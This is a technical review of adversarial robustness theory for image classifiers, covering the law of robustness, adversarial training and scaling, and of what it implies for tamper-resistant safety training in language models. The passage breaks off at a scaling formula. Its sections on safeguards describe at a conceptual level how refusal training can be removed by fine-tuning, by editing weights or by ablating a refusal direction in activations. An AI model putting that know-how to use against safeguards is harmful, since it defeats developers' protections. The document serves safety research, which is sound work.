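# What image-classifier robustness research implies for tamper-resistant AI safety

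## Adversarial images, safety training and tampering

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Tamper resistance is the ability of a model's safeguards to survive when someone alters the model itself. Researchers have studied adversarial robustness for more than a decade, mostly on image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes such as "cat" or "truck". Work on tamper resistance is newer and concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models to decline dangerous requests, but anyone who has a copy of one can usually undo that training with little effort. Because the image research has more theory behind it, it might seem to indicate what a lasting safeguard would require. One possible inference is that the safeguard would have to be spread over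 many internal dimensions and require a substantially larger model.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added faint noise to a photograph of a panda (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). The classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the two images and notes that a human sees no change. The noise moved each value in the picture by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. For each value, Goodfellow and his co-authors calculated whether a step up or down would increase the model's error, and moved it in that direction.

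To compare models, researchers need an agreed limit on how much an attacker may change a picture. A digital picture stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, which means an attacker may raise or lower each colour value by at most 8 of the 255 steps. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the usual limit is 4/255. The change to the panda picture was well within both limits.

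Changes this small can do so much damage because their effects add up across many input values. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of *n* input values by a weight and adding the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the score can rise by about 96 × *m*, as much as if 96 typical values had gone from fully dark to fully bright. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like simple sums, and later researchers have proposed several other explanations.

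Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can try every allowed change, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs on which all of them fail. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) notes that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed. It also reports that a standard, undefended CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

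Defended models do much better under attack but are less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 limit gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, and 75.28% right under attack. After a decade of work, the best defended model still gets about a quarter of a set of easy pictures wrong under attack.

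Nearly all of these defended models come from adversarial training, which means training on the worst allowed changes to each example, found anew as the model learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form as a problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right)$$

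Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label and *L* for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. The change to the picture is δ, and the condition under "max" keeps every entry of δ within the limit ε. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The developer solves the outer minimization by choosing θ to keep the average loss under these worst-case changes as low as possible.

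Training alternates between the two. An attack alters a batch of pictures in several small steps that each raise the loss, and brings the changes back within the allowed range whenever a step exceeds it. The developer's algorithm then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, and the attack starts again against the adjusted model. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and reached very similar losses each time, which suggests that the attack comes close to the worst change that attacks of this type can find. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

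### How a language model learns to refuse

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then train it to behave as an assistant. It learns to refuse requests during this second stage.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample replies. The developer pairs harmful prompts with refusals and ordinary prompts with helpful answers, then adjusts the model to make those replies more probable. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) the quantity to minimise is

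$$\alpha \sum_{\text{harmful prompts}} \ell(\text{prompt}, \text{refusal}) \;+\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{benign prompts}} \ell(\text{prompt}, \text{answer})$$

where ℓ is small when the model finds the sample reply probable, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of safety against usefulness. It does not take much data. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which relies here on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, a training mix with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

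Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more probable. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its model of that name, describes one way to produce the scores. A separate model learns to score replies by training on pairs in which one reply is better than the other. When the prompt is harmful, the better reply is the safe one. The training also includes harmless prompts, where the worse reply is a needless refusal.

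Developers no longer teach models only flat refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which calculates the reward by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe reply gets no reward however useful it is, and a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can score higher than a bare "no". NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) sorts prompts by the response they call for, such as helpline information, a refusal with a brief explanation, or an answer to the harmless part of the request. The model then trains on short written reasoning followed by the reply.

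### Inputs, activations and weights

All of this training changes a model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They are stored in a file and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular prompt. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer takes in a list of activations for every token, combines it with that layer's weights and passes a new list to the next layer. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) examined a small model with 16 layers and about one billion weights, in which the activation for one token at one layer is a list of 2,048 numbers.

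Such a list is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so one can measure how far it lies along any given direction. A refusal direction is one that strongly influences whether the model refuses. Direction ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along a given direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

Someone who wants to get past a safeguard can therefore change the input, the activations or the weights. Any user can reword a prompt, and a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse is called a jailbreak. A person can also alter the activations midway through the computation, for instance by direction ablation, or alter the weights by training the model further or editing the numbers directly. A change to the weights is permanent, and the altered file is as easy to copy as the original.

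*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "tampering" for changes to weights or activations, and the word has that meaning below. Tampering need not be hostile. For example, a company can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

What a person can change depends on where the model runs. Customers of a company that keeps its weights private can normally change only the input, though some companies sell a fine-tuning service that they supervise. Anyone who has the weights file can run the whole computation on their own machines and change any number in it. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models for download, so anyone can do this to those models. A private model's weights can also be stolen, or leaked by an employee. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*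 that users of a downloaded model can switch off any separate filter that came with it, and that a developer who discovers a problem after release can't reliably recall the copies. Any remaining protection therefore has to be in the weights themselves.

Tamper resistance is a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make tampering harder. Tamper resistance therefore means how well a safeguard survives tampering of a stated kind and budget. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, set the budget at 1,000 to 5,000 steps of further training. They exclude attackers who could afford a large part of the cost of the original training, since those attackers could build a model without safeguards. They also note that a developer could get excellent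 tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. Any test must therefore also check that the model is still useful.

### Measures of dimension

Statements that robustness or safety needs "more dimensions" can mean quite different things, depending on what the speaker is counting.

The number of parameters serves here as the measure of a model's capacity, or how much it can represent. Input dimension is the number of values in one input. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 values, and an ImageNet image at the usual size of 224 × 224 has 150,528. Parameter count and input dimension can vary independently, because both small and large networks can take images of either size.

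Other measures describe how a collection of points spreads out. Take the activations of a language model on a thousand prompts and write them as the rows of a table, or matrix. Any matrix has a set of singular values, each of which belongs to one of a set of perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the rows, taken together, extend along it. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. In practice rank is a poor guide, because a trace of noise in a direction counts as much as the strongest signal. Two other measures give strong directions more weight. Writing σ₁, σ₂ and so on for the singular values, with σ₁ the largest, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances of the points along its perpendicular directions, they are

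$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} \qquad\qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Suppose a matrix has singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1. All four are above zero, so the rank is 4. Their squares are 100, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 103, and dividing this sum by the largest square gives a stable rank of 1.03. The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. If the rows average to zero, these eigenvalues are the same squares divided by the number of rows, which cancels in the ratio. The participation ratio is then 103² / (100² + 1 + 1 + 1), or 10,609 / 10,003, which is about 1.06. Both the stable rank and the participation ratio are close to 1 because the matrix has, in effect, one direction. If all four singular values were equal, all three measures would be 4.

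When the rows do not average to zero, the two effective measures treat the shift that all the points share differently. It does not affect the participation ratio, because a covariance matrix describes spread around the average, but it can dominate the stable rank. This matters for refusal because Labunets computes stable rank on the differences between activations for harmful prompts and the average activation for harmless ones, and the shift those differences share is the refusal direction. Both measures also weight a direction by its size alone, although a direction along which activations vary little may still affect what a model does.

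The last measure is the dimension of a class's accepted set, which is all the inputs that the model confidently assigns to that class. Salvatore and colleagues call this set the "perceptual manifold" and require at least 90% confidence. For "cat", it contains every possible image that the network is at least 90% confident is a cat, including any that look like static to a person. To estimate the set's dimension, they start from random noise, adjust the image until the network is confident, repeat this many times and compute the participation ratio of the results. A second estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gives a lower bound. The dimension describes a region of input space, and it can be large or small whatever the rank of the network's activations.

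### From robust classifiers to tamper-resistant safety

With these terms in place, the inference from image classifiers to safety training comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Robust fitting needs many parameters. Mądry and colleagues reported that networks need significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered pictures. The geometry makes this plausible: a boundary that must keep clear of a whole box of allowed changes around every picture has to bend more than one that merely separates the pictures themselves. A later theorem, the law of robustness, puts a bound on the number of parameters that a smooth fit requires.

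2. Robustness depends on which features a model uses, and robust features need more dimensions. A robust feature is a pattern that still predicts the label after the worst allowed change, as the broad outline of an animal might. A brittle feature, such as a faint texture, predicts the label only as long as nobody interferes with it. On this view a network that has to give up its brittle features must assemble its answer from a larger number of robust ones.

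3. Refusal is brittle because it occupies few dimensions. If a model's decision to refuse runs largely through one direction in its activations, then removing that direction removes the refusal and leaves most other abilities intact. Labunets links this weakness to low stable rank and argues that a less concentrated refusal would survive the loss of any single direction better. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, name refusal that "isn't concentrated in a few fragile components" as one of three properties that safe training should have. The others are that safety gains cost no general capability and that small, targeted edits can correct the safety behaviour. None of the three training methods they compared achieved all three properties.

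4. What holds for changed inputs holds for tampering. In both cases an opponent with a limited budget looks for the most damaging change, and the defender prepares for it in advance. Tamirisa and colleagues took the parallel literally and carried adversarial training over from inputs to weights. Their method minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\, L_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}} \cdot L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

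In this formula the attack changes the weights θ, whereas in adversarial training for images it changes the picture *x*. The first term is small when the safeguard still works after the attack, and the second is small when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λs set how much each term counts. The formula averages over a sample of attacks instead of using only the worst one.

The conclusion is that a tamper-resistant safeguard must be high-dimensional, meaning that it involves so many directions in a model's activations that removing a small set of them would not remove the safeguard. It must also take up a substantial share of the model's parameters, which leaves less capacity for everything else. If that is right, current refusal training fails under tampering because it uses too little capacity, and choosing better examples or scores would not fix it unless the safeguard also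 used more capacity. Developers of small open-weight models would have the most difficulty, since their models have the least capacity to spare and they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

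## What the law of robustness proves

The claim that robust fitting needs many parameters has the strongest mathematical support of the four premises. It rests on the law of robustness, a theorem about smooth functions that fit noisy training data.

Smoothness here means having a small Lipschitz constant. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. For example, a classifier might output a single number, near +1 for cats and near −1 for dogs, whose sign decides the answer. If its Lipschitz constant is *L*, the output cannot fall from +1 to 0 unless the input moves by at least 1/*L*, so a small constant rules out adversarial examples within that distance. A large constant does not prove that adversarial examples exist, because the function might be steep only far from any real picture.

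### The theorem and its conditions

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured the law in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, for networks that output a weighted sum of their neurons' outputs. About *n*/*d* neurons are enough to memorise *n* arbitrary labels for inputs with *d* dimensions. They predicted that a network of this minimal size must have a Lipschitz constant of order √*d*, and that preventing the constant from growing with *d* takes about *n* neurons, one for each example. In a small experiment, the steepest slope they found stayed roughly level as *d* grew when the network had *n* neurons, but rose in proportion to √*d* when it had only 10*n*/*d*.

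The following year Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version that covers almost any kind of model, including deep networks. For *n* training examples with *d*-dimensional inputs *x* and labels *y* between −1 and 1, and a model *f* with *p* parameters, it reads

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\tilde{\Omega}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

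The left side is the model's average squared error on its training data. The noise level σ² is the variance in the labels that remains once the input is known, and ε is how far the training error falls below σ². This ε is different from the attacker's limit, which is usually written with the same letter. Ω̃ means "at least of this order, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors".

With ε and σ fixed, keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded as the problem grows requires *p* to be of order *nd*. Fitting the data alone takes about *n* parameters, by the rule that *n* equations need *n* unknowns, so smoothness multiplies the requirement by *d*. With high probability over the draw of the training data, the bound holds for every function in the model class at once, so a better training algorithm cannot get around it.

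One condition concerns where the inputs come from. Isoperimetry requires that every smooth function be nearly constant on most of the input distribution. For a function with Lipschitz constant *L* and mean value E[*f*], the condition is

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f]|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

where *c* is a constant that depends on the distribution. With *d* = 100 and *c* = *L* = 1, the chance that *f* differs from its mean by 0.5 or more is below 1 in 100,000. Suitably scaled Gaussian distributions satisfy the condition, as do uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres and cubes. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, so the data may form separate clusters. Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and they probably occupy a region with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. For some curved surfaces inside a larger space,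 Bubeck and Sellke could prove the law with the surface's own dimension in place of *d*. They hope that something similar holds for real images, and on that basis they made a comparison with the image collections MNIST and ImageNet that they call highly speculative.

The labels must also be noisy (σ² > 0). Without noise, they might follow a smooth rule that a small model could represent exactly, and no lower bound on size would be possible. Suppose the true labels are +1 and −1 and someone flips a random 10% of them. The best prediction for an input whose true label is +1 is 0.8, and σ² is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A model whose average squared error on the training data is clearly below 0.36 has memorised some of the flips.

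Finally, the model's parameters must not be astronomically large, and a small change in them must change the function only slightly. Without these limits, a single real number with unlimited digits could hold any amount of information. Bubeck and Sellke point out that one such number could index a list of approximately all smooth functions, so a model with one parameter could fit anything. They also built a three-layer network that violates the law by using enormous weights. Actual networks store each weight in a few bytes, so this condition is mild in practice. For a network with *D* layers, the general bound weakens by a factor of √*D*, but this factor nearly disappears if the layers together can magnify their input only moderately.

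### Why it is true

The proof begins by fixing a single function *f* before drawing the data, whose labels are random signs. The mean of *f* must be at least 1 away from either +1 or −1. If it is at least 1 away from −1, then by isoperimetry the chance that *f* takes the value −1 at a random input is at most about exp(−*d*/*L*²), ignoring constants. Roughly half of the *n* examples have the label −1, and since the examples are independent, the chance that *f* fits all of them is the product of the individual chances, which is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²).

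A model class contains many functions, and one of them might fit by luck. If there are *N* of them, the chance that at least one fits is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

$$N \times e^{-nd/L^2}$$

The logarithm of this number is log *N* − *nd*/*L*², so the number is tiny unless log *N* is at least about *nd*/*L*². A class is therefore likely to contain a fitting function only if *L* is at least of order √(*nd*/log *N*).

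The last step is to count the functions. A model with *p* real-valued parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but nearby parameter values give nearly the same function, so a fine grid of values is enough to approximate them all. With *m* grid values for each parameter there are *m*^*p* combinations, so log *N* = *p* log *m*, and the bound becomes √(*nd*/(*p* log *m*)). The factor log *m* is one of the logarithms that Ω̃ leaves out. On a computer, parameters are already limited to a finite grid. A network with *p* 16-bit weights can represent at most 2^(16*p*) different functions, so log *N* is at most about 11*p*.

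The full theorem assumes only that the training error is below the noise level, which is weaker than assuming a perfect fit. Bubeck and Sellke split each label into a predictable part and a noise part *z*, then expand the squared error. Except with small probability, a function whose error is ε below the noise level must correlate with the noise, with an average *f*(*x*)·*z* over the training set of at least ε/4. For any function fixed in advance, the part of this average that depends on how *f* varies is centred on zero with a spread of order *L*/√(*nd*), and the counting argument then applies as before.

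The theorem can be read as counting the information a model needs to store to fit random labels with a smooth function. Random labels follow no pattern, so the model has to memorise them, and its parameters can hold about *p* log *m* units of information. A smooth function is nearly constant over most of the input space, so each label it fits uses a large amount of that capacity, about *d*/*L*² units. A steep function can fit the same labels with less.

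### A worked example

With *n* = 10,000 examples in *d* = 100 dimensions, *nd* is one million. We ignore constants, logarithms and the factor ε/σ.

| Parameters | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant | Largest safe distance the constant could guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | about 3.2 | about 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is 1/*L*, the distance an input must move before an output of +1 can reach zero. For comparison, two random points on a unit sphere in 100 dimensions are about 1.4 apart. Because of the square root, halving the bound on *L* takes four times as many parameters. Beyond a million parameters the formula gives bounds below 1, but these have no practical meaning because a function that equals +1 at one point and −1 at another 1.4 away must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4, however many parameters it has.

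Ignoring constants makes a large difference in this example. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) restates the theorem with every constant written out. Its bound includes a factor of 1/512, and its conditions require more than 11,000 training examples even in the most favourable case, so this version does not apply here. If it did, the bound at 10,000 parameters would be at most about 0.01 instead of 10. A more careful proof might improve these constants. For now, the theorem establishes how the required network size grows with *n* and *d*, but it cannot show that a particular network is too small.

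### Tightness, distillation and early stopping

The growth rate can hardly be improved, because a simple construction nearly achieves it. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump at every training input. Each bump equals the label at its center and falls to zero by distance 1. Random points in high dimensions are almost all more than 1 apart, so no bump changes the value at another training point. The sum of the bumps fits every label and has a bounded Lipschitz constant. Specifying this sum takes the *d* coordinates and the label of each training point, which is *n*(*d* + 1) numbers, or 1,010,000 in the example above.

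With fewer parameters, one can first project the inputs onto a fixed subspace with *p*/*n* dimensions and put the bumps there. With 100,000 parameters, the subspace has 10 dimensions. Projecting from 100 dimensions to 10 multiplies typical distances by √(10/100), or about 0.32, so the bumps must be about 3.2 times as steep, as in the table. The construction stops working when the subspace has fewer dimensions than about the logarithm of *n*, so it does not quite extend down to 10,000 parameters.

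This function is a smoothed lookup table. It stores each example's position and label, and it has learned nothing about cats. Bubeck and colleagues already remarked that, if their conjecture held, essentially nothing could beat this trivial solution. The factor *d* in the theorem is, in effect, the number of parameters needed to record the position of each example.

Distillation, which means training a large network and then training a small one to imitate it, does not avoid that requirement, because the theorem covers every function the small network can represent, however its weights were found. Pruning a large network, by setting most of its *p* weights to zero and keeping *s* of them, helps only slightly more. There are at most *p*^*s* ways to choose which weights survive, which adds at most *s* log *p* to the logarithm in the proof. In the bound, *s* then replaces *p*, and the size of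 the original network enters only through a logarithm. Peter says that Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) refined this case with an effective parameter count that includes how much the choice of surviving weights depends on the data.

The theorem applies only to functions whose training error is below the noise level, so a developer can avoid it by stopping training once the error reaches that level. Suppose the inputs in the example form two tight Gaussian clusters, centred on a unit vector *u* and on −*u*, with true labels +1 and −1, and that 10% of the labels are flipped. The function 0.8 × (*u*·*x*) has 100 parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 0.8. Its training error is about 0.37, just above the noise level of 0.36. It gives the correct sign for practically every input, and a typical input has to move a distance of about 1 before the sign changes. A model about as smooth as this one would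 need on the order of a million parameters to get the error well below 0.36, and all the additional parameters would go into reproducing the mistakes in the labels.

Bubeck and Sellke regard experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) as confirming that early stopping works in practice. Those experiments concerned robust overfitting, in which continued adversarial training improves results on attacked training examples but worsens them on new ones. The law of robustness relates training error to the Lipschitz constant and does not address new examples. Bubeck and Sellke called the link to performance on new data under attack a "fantastic open problem".

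More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up that problem. On new data no function can have an average squared error below σ², with or without an attacker. On the training data, an attacker who may move each input by a distance ρ can raise the error of a smooth function only so far. A function that fits ε below the noise level must therefore show a gap between the two errors under attack of at least

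$$\varepsilon-2L\rho\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}-L^2\rho^2$$

With σ² = 0.36, ε = 0.1, *L* = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.046. So even a function large enough to memorise noise smoothly will look more robust on its training data than it really is. More and colleagues use this gap to derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. Over the whole class of smooth functions, the bound is of order *n*^(1/*d*). For functions with small error under attack, it also depends on ρ. Neither bound depends directly on the number of parameters, and they note that this would change only under further assumptions such as isoperimetry.

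### Other assumptions about the data

How many parameters the law requires depends heavily on the distribution of the inputs. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assume only that the inputs lie in a bounded region, and obtain a lower bound of order √(*n*/*p*), without the factor *d*. In the worked example, this bound reaches 1 at 10,000 parameters, a hundredth of the earlier figure. They conclude that order *n* parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on a general distribution, though the weaker bound does not show that such a fit can be achieved. For inputs that satisfy isoperimetry, the requirement of order *nd* still stands.

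Wu and colleagues also present their bound as confirming the two-layer conjecture for networks with moderate weights, but they seem to have confused neurons with parameters. The conjectured bound has the number of neurons under the square root, and each neuron has about *d* parameters. In terms of parameters, it is the stronger bound √(*nd*/*p*), which Bubeck and Sellke had proved for moderate weights.

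Some distributions fall between these two cases, with extreme values that are rare, but less rare than under a Gaussian. For these, Bubeck and Sellke sketched a bound of order *n*√*d*/*p*, which in the example reaches 1 at 100,000 parameters. Peter shows that the original bound of √(*nd*/*p*) still holds as long as the number of parameters is at most a modest multiple of the number of examples, roughly 16 at best. For much larger models the bound weakens, and he constructs a distribution for which this weakening is unavoidable. Requiring smoothness can thus multiply the number of parameters needed by *d*, by √*d* or perhaps not at all, and nobody knows which of these best describes photographs, let alone the text that a language model processes.

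Wu and colleagues have another bound that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Any function that fits the data below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of order at least *n*^(1/*d*), because many points in a bounded region must lie close together and some close neighbours will have different labels. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, *n*^(1/*d*) is only 1.1. The bound becomes restrictive when the number of examples is exponential in the dimension, and then even a larger model can't fit the data smoothly.

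Two technical limits of the original theorem also matter little. First, the theorem uses Euclidean distance, whereas most image attacks limit the change to each colour value separately. The bounds of Wu and colleagues hold for either measure. Second, the theorem concerns functions with a continuous output, but a classifier that returns only a class label jumps at its boundaries and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to such classifiers by analysing the score that determines the label. A classifier that fits its training data with fewer than order *nd* parameters must have either a score that changes steeply with the input or low confidence in its predictions.

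### The two-layer conjecture with unbounded weights

The 2020 conjecture allowed weights of any size, so Bubeck and Sellke's restriction to moderate weights left it open. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proved it for the most common kind of network, apart from one logarithmic factor. The proof covers neurons whose response consists of straight-line pieces, including the standard ReLU neuron, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

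A grid over the parameters would be infinite if the weights were unlimited, so Shmalo puts the grid over the functions instead. Each ReLU neuron creates a kink in the function along a flat surface in input space. Kinks on different surfaces cannot cancel each other, so if the whole function has Lipschitz constant *L*, no kink can change the slope by more than 2*L*. This means one can rewrite the function with moderate weights, however large the original ones were, and the usual counting works again. The argument only works for two layers, because Bubeck and Sellke's three-layer counterexample rules out the same result for deeper networks.

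The proof also gives a version of the bound that counts distinct kinks in the network's function instead of neurons. A network with a million neurons whose function has only a hundred kinks must obey the bound for a hundred. At least for these networks, extra parameters can make the function smoother only if the model uses them.

The original conjecture remains partly open. Shmalo removes the logarithm only for networks with a single neuron or with about as many neurons as examples. His kink argument fails for neurons with smooth response curves, and for these neurons he has results only for very narrow networks. His was still the most advanced result on the conjecture that Peter listed in a November 2026 literature review.

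### A necessary condition on parameters

Under the law of robustness, a model that fits noisy data smoothly must have many parameters. It does not follow that a model with many parameters is smooth. Wu and colleagues call overparametrization "only a necessary but not sufficient condition". Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on random-feature models, in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the last. By their measure of sensitivity, these models stay non-robust at every size, while a different kind of model becomes robust once it has on the order of *nd* parameters.

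The law of robustness applies only to models that fit their training labels more closely than any general rule could, so it does not show that all robust fitting needs many parameters. For example, a model might learn when to refuse from examples, some of them mislabelled. The law sets a minimum size for this model only if it memorises individual labels, not if it learns a rule and ignores the mislabelled examples.

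The law also sets no minimum on the number of directions that encode a concept. The two-cluster function 0.8 × (*u*·*x*) depends on only one direction, yet it is about as robust as any function could be on that data. A large number of parameters doesn't imply many directions either, since a network can use a million parameters to compute an elaborate function of one direction.

Shmalo's result is the only one in this group of papers that counts directions. It shows that a function which fits random labels exactly, and depends on its input only through *q* directions, has a Lipschitz constant of order at least *n*^(1/*q*)/√*q*, however many parameters it has. With 10,000 examples and constants ignored, this bound is about 71 for two directions and about 5 for four, and it drops below 1 at nine. Memorising noise smoothly therefore takes several directions, though the bound only requires their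 number to grow like the logarithm of the number of examples. The bound concerns input directions used to fit arbitrary labels, whereas refusal directions lie in a model's internal activations and may carry one general distinction, for which a single robust direction can be enough. Both Shmalo's bound and the law of robustness hold the weights fixed and let only the input vary, so neither covers tampering.

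## Whether larger models are more robust in practice

The law of robustness applies only to models that memorise noisy labels, so it leaves open whether ordinary image classifiers need many parameters to be robust. The first experiments on this question varied only network size. Later experiments also varied the training data and training length, and their results were rather different.

### The threshold on MNIST

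Mądry and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their smallest network had two layers of pattern detectors called filters, one with two filters and one with four, followed by a layer of 64 neurons. They repeatedly doubled these numbers to make the larger networks. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit is much looser than the one for CIFAR-10, but people can still read the digits because the images are almost entirely black and white.

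The clearest evidence that robustness needs extra capacity is that the smallest networks could learn to classify unaltered digits accurately, but not digits under attack. Under adversarial training, they ended up giving the same answer for every picture, which is right about 10% of the time. Bubeck and Sellke estimate from a published graph that robust accuracy jumps from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reaches about 95% at 3 million.

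The MNIST experiments also show that capacity alone is not enough for robustness. After four doublings the network has 32 and 64 filters, 1,024 neurons and about 3 million parameters. With ordinary training, a network of this design gets 99.2% of unaltered digits right but only 6.4% under a single-step attack. With adversarial training, it gets 89.3% right under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. But networks trained only against single-step attacks learned to recognise those attacks and had no robustness to multi-step attacks.

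### The comparison with the law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke compared the MNIST threshold with their formula, under which a smooth fit needs about *n* × *d* parameters, where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is their dimension. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures. For *d* they used an effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the pictures vary, instead of the 784 pixels, and assumed it was between 15 and 150. The formula then gives 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiment, networks became robust somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The classical rule of one parameter per example would give tens of thousands.

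Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, based on 14 million pictures and an effective dimension about a hundredth of the 200,000 values in each picture. The robust ImageNet networks of the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke therefore raised the possibility that there were no good robust models for ImageNet simply because networks were too small.

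They acknowledged that this comparison relies on unproven assumptions. The theorem requires noisy labels, but nearly all of MNIST's labels are correct, so they used the error rate of good ordinary models, a couple of per cent, as the noise level. They also had to assume that the theorem still holds when changes are limited per pixel, when accuracy is measured on new pictures, and when an effective dimension replaces the actual one.

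The effective dimension matters most for the ImageNet figure. Bubeck and Sellke cite published estimates of slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. Their range for MNIST starts close to the published estimate, but their ImageNet prediction implies a dimension between about 700 and 7,000. They argue that higher values are reasonable because tightly packed data behave as if they had more dimensions. Still, a dimension of 40 gives 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. The figure of 14 million pictures also describes the full ImageNet collection, but researchers usually train and test robust classifiers on a part with 1.28 million. Using that number lowers every prediction by another factor of ten. Depending on these choices, the formula predicts between about 50 million and 100 billion parameters, so almost any experimental result would agree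 with it.

### Size, data and training time on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and much of the later progress came from adding artificial ones. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used a better image generator to raise the best robust accuracy to 70.69%, with a network of 267 million parameters.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, then separated the effects of size and data. They adversarially trained eight networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. For pictures of a given quality, the following formula fitted the loss on test pictures well:

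$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

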